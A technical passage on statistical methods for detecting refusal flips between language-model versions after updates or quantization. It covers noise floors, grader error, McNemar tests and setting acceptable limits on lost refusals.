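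Smaller changes are harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, and the next day it wrote one that failed a security test. The paper suggests that the infrastructure had changed, but ordinary random sampling could easily produce a single failure like this. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whom *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites, found that the same GPT version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

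Better evidence comes from a case in which the provider found the cause. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. InfoQ (2025) describes how Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in its servers. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of several models for days at a time. The third, a compiler fault in the step that selects the most probable tokens, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

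Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. An average could miss faults like these partly because unaffected requests dilute them. If a bug affects 16% of requests in its worst hour and spoils one in ten of those answers, average quality falls by only 1.6 points in that hour, and by less at other times. Anthropic also said each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. An evaluation on one platform would have missed a fault present only on another.

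The symptoms included odd characters, broken code and poorer answers, but it is unclear whether any refusals flipped. A provider could detect such flips in future by regularly sending a fixed set of harmful requests through every platform it uses and comparing each decision with the one it recorded when it first evaluated the model.

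## Separating real flips from random variation and grading errors

If 5% of decisions flip after an update, the update may not have caused every flip. Some decisions might have flipped if the evaluator had run the baseline twice. Other flips may appear only because the grader labelled two similar replies differently. The *noise floor* is the flip rate when nothing relevant has changed, and any other flip rate is hard to interpret without it.

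### Flips between identical models

If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% at $p = 0.95$. On 1,000 such prompts, two runs of the same model would show about 95 flips, roughly half in each direction, and nearly equal refusal rates. An evaluator who thought the runs came from two different versions might conclude that an update had made the model comply with about 47 prompts it used to refuse.

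Turning off random sampling reduces flips between reruns of the same model but doesn't always eliminate them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its refusal tests with each model always picking the most probable token. Between runs, 12–58% of replies were identical and 1.0–4.3% of refusal labels flipped, with almost no effect on the averages. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, by contrast, rerunning the uncompressed model on one device with different batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions. Because the flip rate between reruns depends on the setup, evaluators have to measure it for their own.

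Blagojevich and Sunderland, in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did this for two models from Cloudflare that choose from a fixed list of options. They counted flips among 2,400 decisions:

| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, 16-bit model in vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Server restarted, 4-bit model in vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software | 6–8 | 13–16 |
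| Different batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Quantization to 4 bits flipped far more decisions than anything else, so noise can't explain most of those flips. Whether the 8-bit flips exceed noise depends on which restart they are compared with. One 8-bit format flipped 25 decisions in the larger model. It ran in llama.cpp, which reproduced every 16-bit decision after a restart, so the 25 flips clearly exceed the variation measured in that software. They barely exceed the 22 flips from restarting the 4-bit version, which ran in different software.

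A single repeat can also give the wrong noise floor. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the server for the larger model's 4-bit version three times. Two of the runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the third on 22. Restarting the server changed which close decisions flipped, but the number of flips from the original model barely changed, at 137, 139 and 137.

Flips that cancel out can still be real. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, another 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 decisions, compared with about 156 when only the software changed. Of the 1,000 changes, 436 were from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the model lost a net six correct answers.

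### What grading errors add

Suppose a grader mislabels each reply with probability $e$, independently of its other mistakes. An unchanged decision looks like a flip if the grader gets exactly one of the two replies wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. A true flip disappears from the count with the same probability. If the true flip rate is $f$, then

$$\text{apparent flip rate} = f + (1-2f)\cdot 2e(1-e).$$

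An error rate of 5% sounds low, but it gives these results:

| True flip rate | Apparent flip rate | Share of apparent flips that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 9% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 33% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 51% |

An evaluator who knew $e$ could solve for $f$, but the answer is very sensitive to $e$. If the apparent flip rate is 11.1%, the true rate is about 4% when the grader's error rate is 4%, and about 2% when the error rate is 5%. When the error rate is 6%, the formula gives an impossible value just below zero.

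The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If two replies are similar, a grader that misgrades one will probably misgrade the other, and the two mistakes produce no flip. If the errors on the two replies have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false flips falls to $2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$. With $e = 5\%$ and $\rho = 0.8$, that is 1.9% instead of 9.5%, so an evaluator who used the formula for independent errors would subtract far too much.

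Grading errors can also run mostly in one direction. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two graders agreed on whether a reply was a refusal for 97.9% of 2,376 replies from a Gemini model, and their 49 disagreements split almost evenly (25 to 24). They differed much more on whether the model had complied unsafely. The second grader confirmed 147 of the first grader's 152 cases and added 266 more, which raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%.

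*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for a rate when the two kinds of error differ:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $q_1$ is the share of true cases that the grader catches and $q_0$ is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. If a grader catches half of all harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, a measured rate of 10% becomes 20%, and a measured shift of 6 points becomes 12. The correction applies to averages, so it doesn't show which labels were wrong. It also gives the right shift only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions.

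*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives reasons to doubt that. It compared four widely used safety graders with human labels on 6,642 replies from models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders did little better than chance. Another grader had already flagged every reply in the audit as harmful, which left out easy cases such as plain refusals, and people judged only about 22% of the replies harmful. The result therefore doesn't measure the graders' general error rate.

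In the audit, grading accuracy depended on which model wrote the reply. One grader correctly graded 45% of a Llama model's replies to direct harmful requests and 58% of a Gemma model's. An update that changes how a model writes could therefore change the grader's error rate and make the refusal rate appear to shift when it hasn't.

Graders often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Three of the four graders were 51–59% accurate overall, but only 17–30% accurate on replies that all the other graders got wrong. If their errors had been independent, each grader's two accuracies would have been about the same.

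Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that rewording a grader's instructions moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points, with the same grader and the same replies. If two versions are graded under different instructions, their measured rates could therefore differ widely even if they behave the same way.

### Stable totals, unstable verdicts

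A grader can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders ten times each on the same pairs of answers, with randomness turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5%, yet it ranked the same models at the top every time.

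*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found much more instability on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a grader decides which of two models answered a prompt better. The study used 500 prompts and kept both models' answers fixed, so only the grading could vary. GPT-4.1 graded everything three times with the same instructions and randomness turned off. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss between runs. From the first run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

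Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke also chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close comparisons common. The verdict changed on 43.4% of reruns for prompts the grader had scored as exact ties, compared with about 5% for those with the clearest winners. The 21.2% figure is therefore not typical of graders in general. Refusal is also often easier to judge than which of two answers is better.

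Yorke then changed the grader's instructions and compared the results with this floor. The *excess over test–retest disagreement* is the flip rate between two setups minus the average of each setup's disagreement with itself:

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Disagreement with itself | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Description of the task added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
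| Accuracy given priority | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

When the instructions prioritized accuracy, the score hardly moved. A rerun would account for about three-quarters of the changed outcomes, but the remaining 6.7 points were a real effect. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed several other instructions, made the grader far more consistent and raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. A consistent grader may just repeat its mistakes, and without human labels, the study can't show which instructions gave better verdicts.

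Rerunning a grader and taking its most common verdict doesn't fix such mistakes either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models the correlation between one grader's repeated ratings. It describes a small model that accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one test. A majority vote among that model's ratings would usually accept them too.

The excess can be applied to refusals, but it is not a count of flipped prompts. If two versions refuse a prompt with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and all runs are independent, then

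$$\underbrace{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}_{\text{disagreement between versions}} - \underbrace{\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}_{\text{average disagreement with itself}} = (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

An average excess of one percentage point over a test set could mean that 1% of prompts went from certain refusal to certain compliance. It could also mean that the refusal probability fell from 95% to 85% on every prompt, which would lower the refusal rate by 10 points. The excess is good evidence that something changed, but the evaluator has to look at the shift in the refusal rate and at individual prompts to see what changed.

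### Testing whether 4-bit quantization changes refusals

Kaya applied these precautions to three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya pre-registered the study, fixing the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry. Every comparison was paired, and Kaya used McNemar's test to check whether flips in one direction outnumbered those in the other.

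Kaya tested the models in two settings. In one, the models received a harmful request and the start of a compliant reply, and Kaya checked whether they would continue complying. In the other, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning. Kaya turned randomness off in both, and running the same weights again on a sample of 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly.

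Kaya used 8-bit versions of three models to see how many labels would change under a disturbance too small to matter much. The 8-bit versions predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. But in the first setting they wrote different replies to most prompts, and the grader's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models. The rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was significant.

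At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubled, and two real shifts appeared in opposite directions. In the first setting, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that the grader judged harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with 68 flips towards harm and 33 away from it. On the jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 flips towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. Neither model shifted significantly in the other setting, and Qwen3-4B didn't shift significantly in either. Pooling the three models in the first setting would have hidden Qwen2.5-3B's shift, because the combined flips split 138 to 112, which chance could explain.

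After quantization, Llama's refusal rate was also 5.7 percentage points higher on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its shift doesn't mean that quantization made it safer, but Kaya had not planned this comparison.

To find out whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, Kaya took the rounding error that 4-bit quantization adds to each weight and altered it. Some versions shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. Another reversed the sign of every error, and others halved or doubled it. The table shows the change in harmful replies for Qwen and in compliance for Llama, in percentage points:

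| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit quantization | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shifts grew steadily with the error and changed sign when the error was reversed, which would be unlikely if they were only noise. Neither reversed result is significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the effect of the real error. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. For Llama, the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so shuffling may have preserved part of whatever caused that shift.

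The half-size error in Llama barely affected how well the model predicted text, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the 5.8-point drop in compliance. Another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's without a significant net shift in either model.

### How much the grader missed

Kaya also checked the grader by hand, labelling 400 pairs of replies from the first setting. These included all 250 pairs in which the grader had given the two replies different labels, plus 150 chosen at random from the pairs in which it had given both the same label. The two replies in each pair appeared in random order, and Kaya was not shown which version had written each one or how the grader had labelled it.

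After weighting the sample to represent all prompts, the human labels matched the grader's on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies from the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the grader labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. The grader tended to pass these replies, while Kaya tended to count them as harmful.

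These figures also show that the independent-error formula can be far off. If the grader had made independent errors on 22% of Qwen's replies, it would have reported flips on at least 34% of prompts. It reported 18%, so it must often have made the same mistake on both replies in a pair.

Qwen's shift was +19.4 points under the human labels, about three times the +6.2 under the grader's. Human labelling confirmed a difference in only 43 of the 101 pairs that the grader had marked as flips, with 34 towards harm and 9 away from it. Those pairs account for just over 4 of the 19.4 points. The rest is extrapolated from 50 pairs in which the grader had given both responses the same label, and some of these pairs each represent about 16 prompts. That helps explain why the plausible range runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The evidence supports the direction of the shift well but not its size, especially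 since Kaya was the only person labelling.

Kaya concludes that a changed label on one prompt is not evidence that quantization had an effect, because a change with no overall effect can still flip many labels. This is right about general tendencies. But with randomness turned off, an 8-bit model that newly complies with a dangerous request may do so every time, and anyone who sends that request gets help with it, however the model responds to other prompts.

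With random sampling, the original and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B disagreed only slightly more often than two runs of the original did. Two runs of the original disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit version disagreed on 18.1%. Kaya puts the excess at 3.0 points, which could be chance. But judging by the variance Kaya reports, two runs of the 4-bit version disagreed on about 21% of prompts. Yorke's method subtracts the average of the two same-version rates from the 18.1%, which leaves only about 0.3 points. An excess that small is still compatible with a shift of about 5 points in the outcome probability of every prompt.

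### A procedure for measuring flips

The evidence supports a procedure with five steps:

1. **Compare the baseline with itself.** Use the same hardware, serving software, grader and grading instructions as in the real comparison, and restart the server between runs. Do the same for the changed version, because its floor may be different. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of the grader.
2. **Run each prompt several times on both versions.** In Larsen's data for one Llama model, a single reply matched the most common label among 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and three replies were enough to reach 95%.
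3. **Estimate a refusal probability for each prompt.** This takes more replies than finding the most common label. If the true probability is 95%, an estimate from three replies has a standard error of about 13 points, and one from 20 replies about 5. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20–50 replies. To save money, an evaluator can start with a few replies per prompt and add more where the results are mixed or the request is especially dangerous. Prompts selected because they flipped need fresh replies, since some of them were selected by luck.
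4. **Re-grade the changed cases blind.** The reviewer should not know which version wrote which reply. In Kadadekar's batching study, manual review rejected most of the apparent flips. Include a random sample of unchanged cases as well, or the review can remove false flips but never find missed ones.
5. **Report the excess over the noise floor.** If the baseline disagrees with itself on 3% of prompts, the changed version on 5%, and the two versions with each other on 9%, the excess is 5 points. Publish all four numbers, along with the shift and the flips in each direction.

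The excess also needs a margin of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise, one from generating different answers to the same question and one from the choice of questions. Extra replies reduce only the first kind, so 50 replies to each of 20 prompts can measure behavior on those prompts precisely but still leave behavior on other requests uncertain. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a statistical model that separates sources of variation and estimates each test item's difficulty.

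## Testing whether flips made a model worse

Suppose a baseline refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the changed version refuses 890, with 20 harmful flips and 10 beneficial ones. The change may have made the model less likely to refuse, or the imbalance may be due to chance. *McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how easily chance alone could produce such an imbalance.

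### Why only the flips count

The two versions agree on 970 of the requests. Those requests add equally to both refusal rates, so they don't affect the difference. If the update left the underlying refusal rate unchanged, each of the 30 flips is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, so the number of harmful flips behaves like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin.

McNemar's original statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ for $b$ harmful and $c$ beneficial flips, relies on an approximation and treats both directions alike. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use an exact version that looks only for deterioration. Its p-value is the probability of getting at least $b$ heads:

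$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

For 20 harmful and 10 beneficial flips, $p$ is about 0.049, just under the conventional 5% limit. If one of the harmful flips had been beneficial instead, $p$ would have been 0.10.

Comparing only the two refusal rates, as if they came from separate sets of requests, would give a p-value of about 0.23. Pairing the results by request helps because mostly the same requests are easy or hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared variation. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times too large for a typical compressed model with 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate.

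The example is close enough to the limit that the choice of test matters. A two-sided test, which also counts unexpected improvements as evidence of change, doubles the p-value to 0.099. The one-sided test is reasonable if the evaluator decided beforehand to look only for deterioration. However, the exact test is stricter than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that its two-sided version gave false alarms at most 3.7% of the time in their scenarios, instead of the intended 5%. They prefer a *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios, and it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035 for the example.

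The test remains valid when replies are randomly sampled. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that if a case has the same outcome probability under both conditions, a flip is equally likely in either direction. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to subtract the noise floor before testing for a shift. But noise adds flips, which makes a real shift harder to detect.

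### Small drops in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to versions of several Llama models and a Mistral model, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total (20,282 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama). They first ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama with four changes that should not affect its answers, such as repeating the same command or using different hardware. These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores, but accuracy did not fall significantly in any of the four cases.

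The table compares one of those reruns with some compressed versions. A harmful flip here is a right answer that became wrong. The p-values are based on the flips from all the benchmarks combined.

| Model and change | Harmful flips | Beneficial flips | Flip rate | Drop in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | −0.04 points | 0.60 |
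| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 1.73 points | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.29 points | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integer model | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.61 points | 0.00001 |

The second and third rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the third shows a loss of accuracy. That 0.79-point drop would be easy to dismiss without the paired data, especially since the same version scored slightly higher than the original on one benchmark.

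Kübler and colleagues conclude that they can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to real deterioration. That slightly overstates the evidence from the 70B result in the fifth row. The study made 17 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 0.4 p-values of 0.025 or lower on average. The same change clearly harmed the 8B model, which makes the 70B result more believable. But if the true drop is 0.29 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 64% of the time.

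### Combining several benchmarks

An evaluator with several benchmarks, or several categories of harmful request, can combine them in three ways that Kübler and colleagues describe:

- The *pooled test* adds up the harmful flips and the beneficial flips and treats everything as one dataset. It works best when a change does similar damage everywhere.
- The *max-drop test* computes $(b_i-c_i)/\sqrt{b_i+c_i}$ for each benchmark $i$ and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses to see how often chance would produce a largest value that high. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
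- *Fisher's method* combines the separate p-values into $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$. In simulations, its ability to detect damage was between those of the other two.

The choice of test mattered for a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the max-drop test gave 0.014 and Fisher's method 0.013. On GPQA, a science test with only 5% of the questions, 17 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Pooling diluted this drop with results from the larger benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. In principle, this rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

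### How many prompts a test needs

Flips in both directions make a net change harder to establish, as Cormier and colleagues warned in 2016. To reach significance at the one-sided 5% level, at least 9 of 10 flips must go the same way, or 59 of 100, or 527 of 1,000.

The power formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper gives the number of prompts needed. For a flip rate $f$ and a drop $\delta$ in the average,

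$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 f}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for a one-sided 5% test and $z_\beta = 0.842$ for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

| Flip rate | Prompts to detect a 1-point drop | Expected flips, harmful and beneficial | Prompts to detect a half-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,240 | 19 and 6 | 4,900 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 93 and 62 | 12,400 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 340 and 278 | 24,700 |
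| 20% | 12,400 | 1,298 and 1,175 | 49,500 |

The exact test needs somewhat more prompts than this when flips are few. The usual sets of harmful requests are far too small to detect a one-point drop at most of these flip rates. With AdvBench's 520 requests and a 10% flip rate, any drop smaller than about 3.4 points would go undetected more than a fifth of the time.

In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) compared four models with their 4-bit versions on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of 3.2 points. With 500 questions, the smallest drop that a two-sided test can reliably detect is 2.8 points at a 5% flip rate and 4.0 points at a 10% rate. They didn't know the flip rate because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions, so they couldn't tell whether the test could reliably detect a 3.2-point drop. They advise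 evaluators to keep those results, publish the flips in both directions, and state in advance how small a drop the test can detect. A change below that size is "not power-distinguishable", which doesn't mean that it is small.

The test must count each prompt only once. If an evaluator repeated the opening example ten times with identical results and counted every reply separately, 20 and 10 flips would become 200 and 100, and the p-value would fall below one in a million. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores for each prompt before running a permutation test. For each prompt, the test randomly swaps or keeps the two versions' averages. It repeats this many times and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one.

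They also suggest reducing computation by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the 8B model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. The approach is riskier for refusals because it would remove the dangerous requests that the baseline refuses every time, which are the refusals a developer would least want to lose unnoticed.

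### When harmful and beneficial flips balance

Suppose a baseline and a changed version of a model each refuse 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, with 100 harmful and 100 beneficial flips between them. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.53, which is no sign of deterioration, yet for 10% of the requests the baseline refused and the changed version complies. More data wouldn't help, because the test checks whether the average refusal rate fell, and the rate is unchanged.

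With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals on AdvBench and gained about 44. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.30.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation of medical decisions by AI agents. In one scenario, changing a patient's description raised the probability of an action by 10 percentage points in every case. In the other, it raised the probability in some cases and lowered it by the same amount in others. With 300 cases, McNemar's test detected the uniform change 94% of the time and the opposing changes 5% of the time, which is about its false alarm rate. Counting flips would hardly have helped, because the flip rate was about 12% in both scenarios and the change in description accounted for less than one percentage point of that. Detecting opposing changes this small requires several replies to each case with each description.

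Larger changes are easier to find because the evaluator can report harmful flips separately. In the example with 100 flips each way, the harmful flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8–12%. The noise floor affects this rate, though it doesn't bias McNemar's test.

If the losses and gains fall in different categories, as in the earlier example of weapons and fraud, the max-drop test can also detect the losses.

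### Are flips damage in themselves?

Dutta and colleagues disagree with Kübler and colleagues about how much flips matter when accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues argue that compression is meant to produce a drop-in replacement, so developers should judge a compressed model by how closely it imitates the original. They also think flips are a sign of damage that multiple-choice accuracy misses. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation tasks, GPT-4 gave their largest Llama model 7.4 out of 10 at full precision and gave six compressed versions 6.8–7.2.

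This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Some compressed versions of a smaller Llama model scored higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could explain some of the drops. Even the one compression scheme that caused few flips scored 0.2 points below the original.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nothing important has changed, and that no natural threshold separates an acceptable number of flips from a worrying one. Deterioration does have a natural threshold, because an unharmed model should have as many flips in one direction as in the other. They also object to dismissing accuracy changes of up to 2% as negligible, since many such changes are statistically significant. Their counterexample to judging models by flips is the 8-bit floating-point version of the 8B model, which lost no accuracy but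 would fail a rule that flagged any flip rate of 5% or more.

But Dutta and colleagues never proposed that rule. They call flips "only a warning" and accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the intended use. The noise floor also provides part of the missing threshold, since the changes that should have had no effect flipped at most 2.8% of scores. The 8-bit version flipped 8.7%, so it behaved differently from the original even though it was as accurate.

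Kübler and colleagues' test checks whether a model became worse on average at the kind of task in the benchmark, while Dutta and colleagues' flip count measures whether it still behaves like the model the developer evaluated. For general knowledge questions, average performance is usually what matters, because one question is as good a sample of the skill as another. The average is also enough for someone who wants to know how often a randomly chosen harmful request will succeed. But a developer who approved the baseline after reviewing its answers to particular dangerous requests needs the flip count, and also needs to know which of those answers changed.

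## Setting limits on harmful flips

A developer who has counted the harmful flips in an update still has to decide how many are too many. Most published limits are round numbers with little explanation. A better approach is to derive a maximum flip rate from the harm the developer wants to prevent, then calculate how many prompts it would take to show that an update stays below that rate.

### From harm to a rate

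A limit on lost refusals should be set as a share of the baseline's refusals, as in ConditionalFlip, so that prompts the baseline didn't refuse can't dilute it. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts, the baseline refuses 200, and the changed version complies with 20 of those. The loss is 2% of the prompts but 10% of the refusals. To project the limit onto real traffic, the developer has to multiply it by the number of requests the baseline refuses, not by all requests.

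Next come the consequences. A harmful flip rate of 0.01% sounds negligible, but on 10 million relevant requests a day it means 1,000 new answers to harmful requests every day. How much that matters depends on what the answers contain, so each kind of request needs its own limit:

$$\text{highest acceptable flip rate} = \frac{\text{new harmful answers the developer would accept per day}}{\text{requests the baseline refuses per day}}.$$

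The table applies this to invented figures. The last column shows how many refused prompts a developer would have to test, without finding any harmful flips, to support the limit.

| Kind of request | Refused per day | Acceptable new answers | Highest flip rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | 1,000,000 | 10,000 a day | 1% | 300 |
| Fraud | 100,000 | 100 a day | 0.1% | 3,000 |
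| Mass-casualty weapons | 1,000 | 1 every ten days | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The column of acceptable answers is the hardest to fill in because the developer will usually have to guess how often a new answer causes harm. The user may do nothing with the answer, or could have found the same information elsewhere. But if the developer writes the guess down, other people can dispute it, which is difficult when they are given only a figure like "2%".

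### What a clean result proves

If the true flip rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of finding no flips among $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts. Finding no harmful flips on the 520 requests in AdvBench would only rule out rates above about 0.6%, even if the baseline refused every request. On 10 million refused requests a day, a rate at that limit would produce roughly 58,000 new answers.

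The prompts also have to be independent. Fifty paraphrases of one request are closer to one instance than to fifty.

Requiring a test to show no harmful flips rejects many good updates. With 3,000 prompts, a version whose true flip rate is half the 0.1% limit passes only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a rate about one-thirteenth of the limit. A larger test can allow a few flips and still support the same limit. With about 10,500 prompts and up to five flips allowed, the version at half the limit passes 57% of the time.

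When there are flips, the *Wilson interval* gives a range for the true rate. For $k$ flips among $n$ prompts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Two flips among 3,000 prompts give an estimate of 0.07% and a range of 0.02% to 0.24%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would run from −0.03% to 0.16%, which includes impossible negative rates and puts the upper end too low. The developer should compare the upper end of the first range, 0.24%, with the limit, so this version fails a limit of 0.1% even though the estimate is below it. For the 20 lost refusals out of 200, the range is 6.6% to 14.9%.

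A test that finds no significant effect doesn't by itself set a limit this tight. The batching test couldn't detect effects below 4.7 points, and Kadadekar notes that effects that small could still matter in a very high-volume service. At 10 million requests a day, a 4.7-point shift amounts to 470,000 decisions daily.

### Lists on which no flip is acceptable

For some requests, a developer may want every refusal to survive. A list of these is not a sample from anything, because the developer cares about those particular requests, so the 3/n rule isn't needed to interpret a clean result on them. The difficulty is random variation. If the list has 500 prompts and each has a 0.2% chance of flipping at random, the chance of at least one flip is

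$$1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 63\%.$$

A rule that blocked a release at the first failure would block most harmless updates, and people would probably look for ways around it.

A failure should lead to repeat runs before it blocks a release. Suppose the evaluator runs both versions another 20 times on each prompt that flipped, and blocks the release only if the flip recurs. This rule would block a harmless update only about 4% of the time. If the update had raised the chance of compliance on a prompt from zero to 20%, the reruns would catch it 99% of the time. But a single initial run would miss that prompt 80% of the time, and the prompt would then not be rerun. Running every prompt five times at the start cuts the chance of a miss to 33%, but produces more false alarms to check.

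"Harmless" here only means that the update didn't change the odds. If both versions answer a dangerous request once in 500 attempts, a flip between them counts as harmless, even though a persistent user can still get the answer.

Reruns also tempt developers to keep testing until the model passes. Under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on updates to AI medical devices, a manufacturer whose update fails its acceptance criteria should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it investigates the cause and finds that the failure was unrelated to the planned change. A chatbot developer could adopt a similar rule by setting the number of reruns beforehand and keeping the first failure on record.

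A fixed list also loses its value if developers train the model on it or tune filters to it, because the model may then pass without being any safer on similar requests. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop their developers from learning too much about it.

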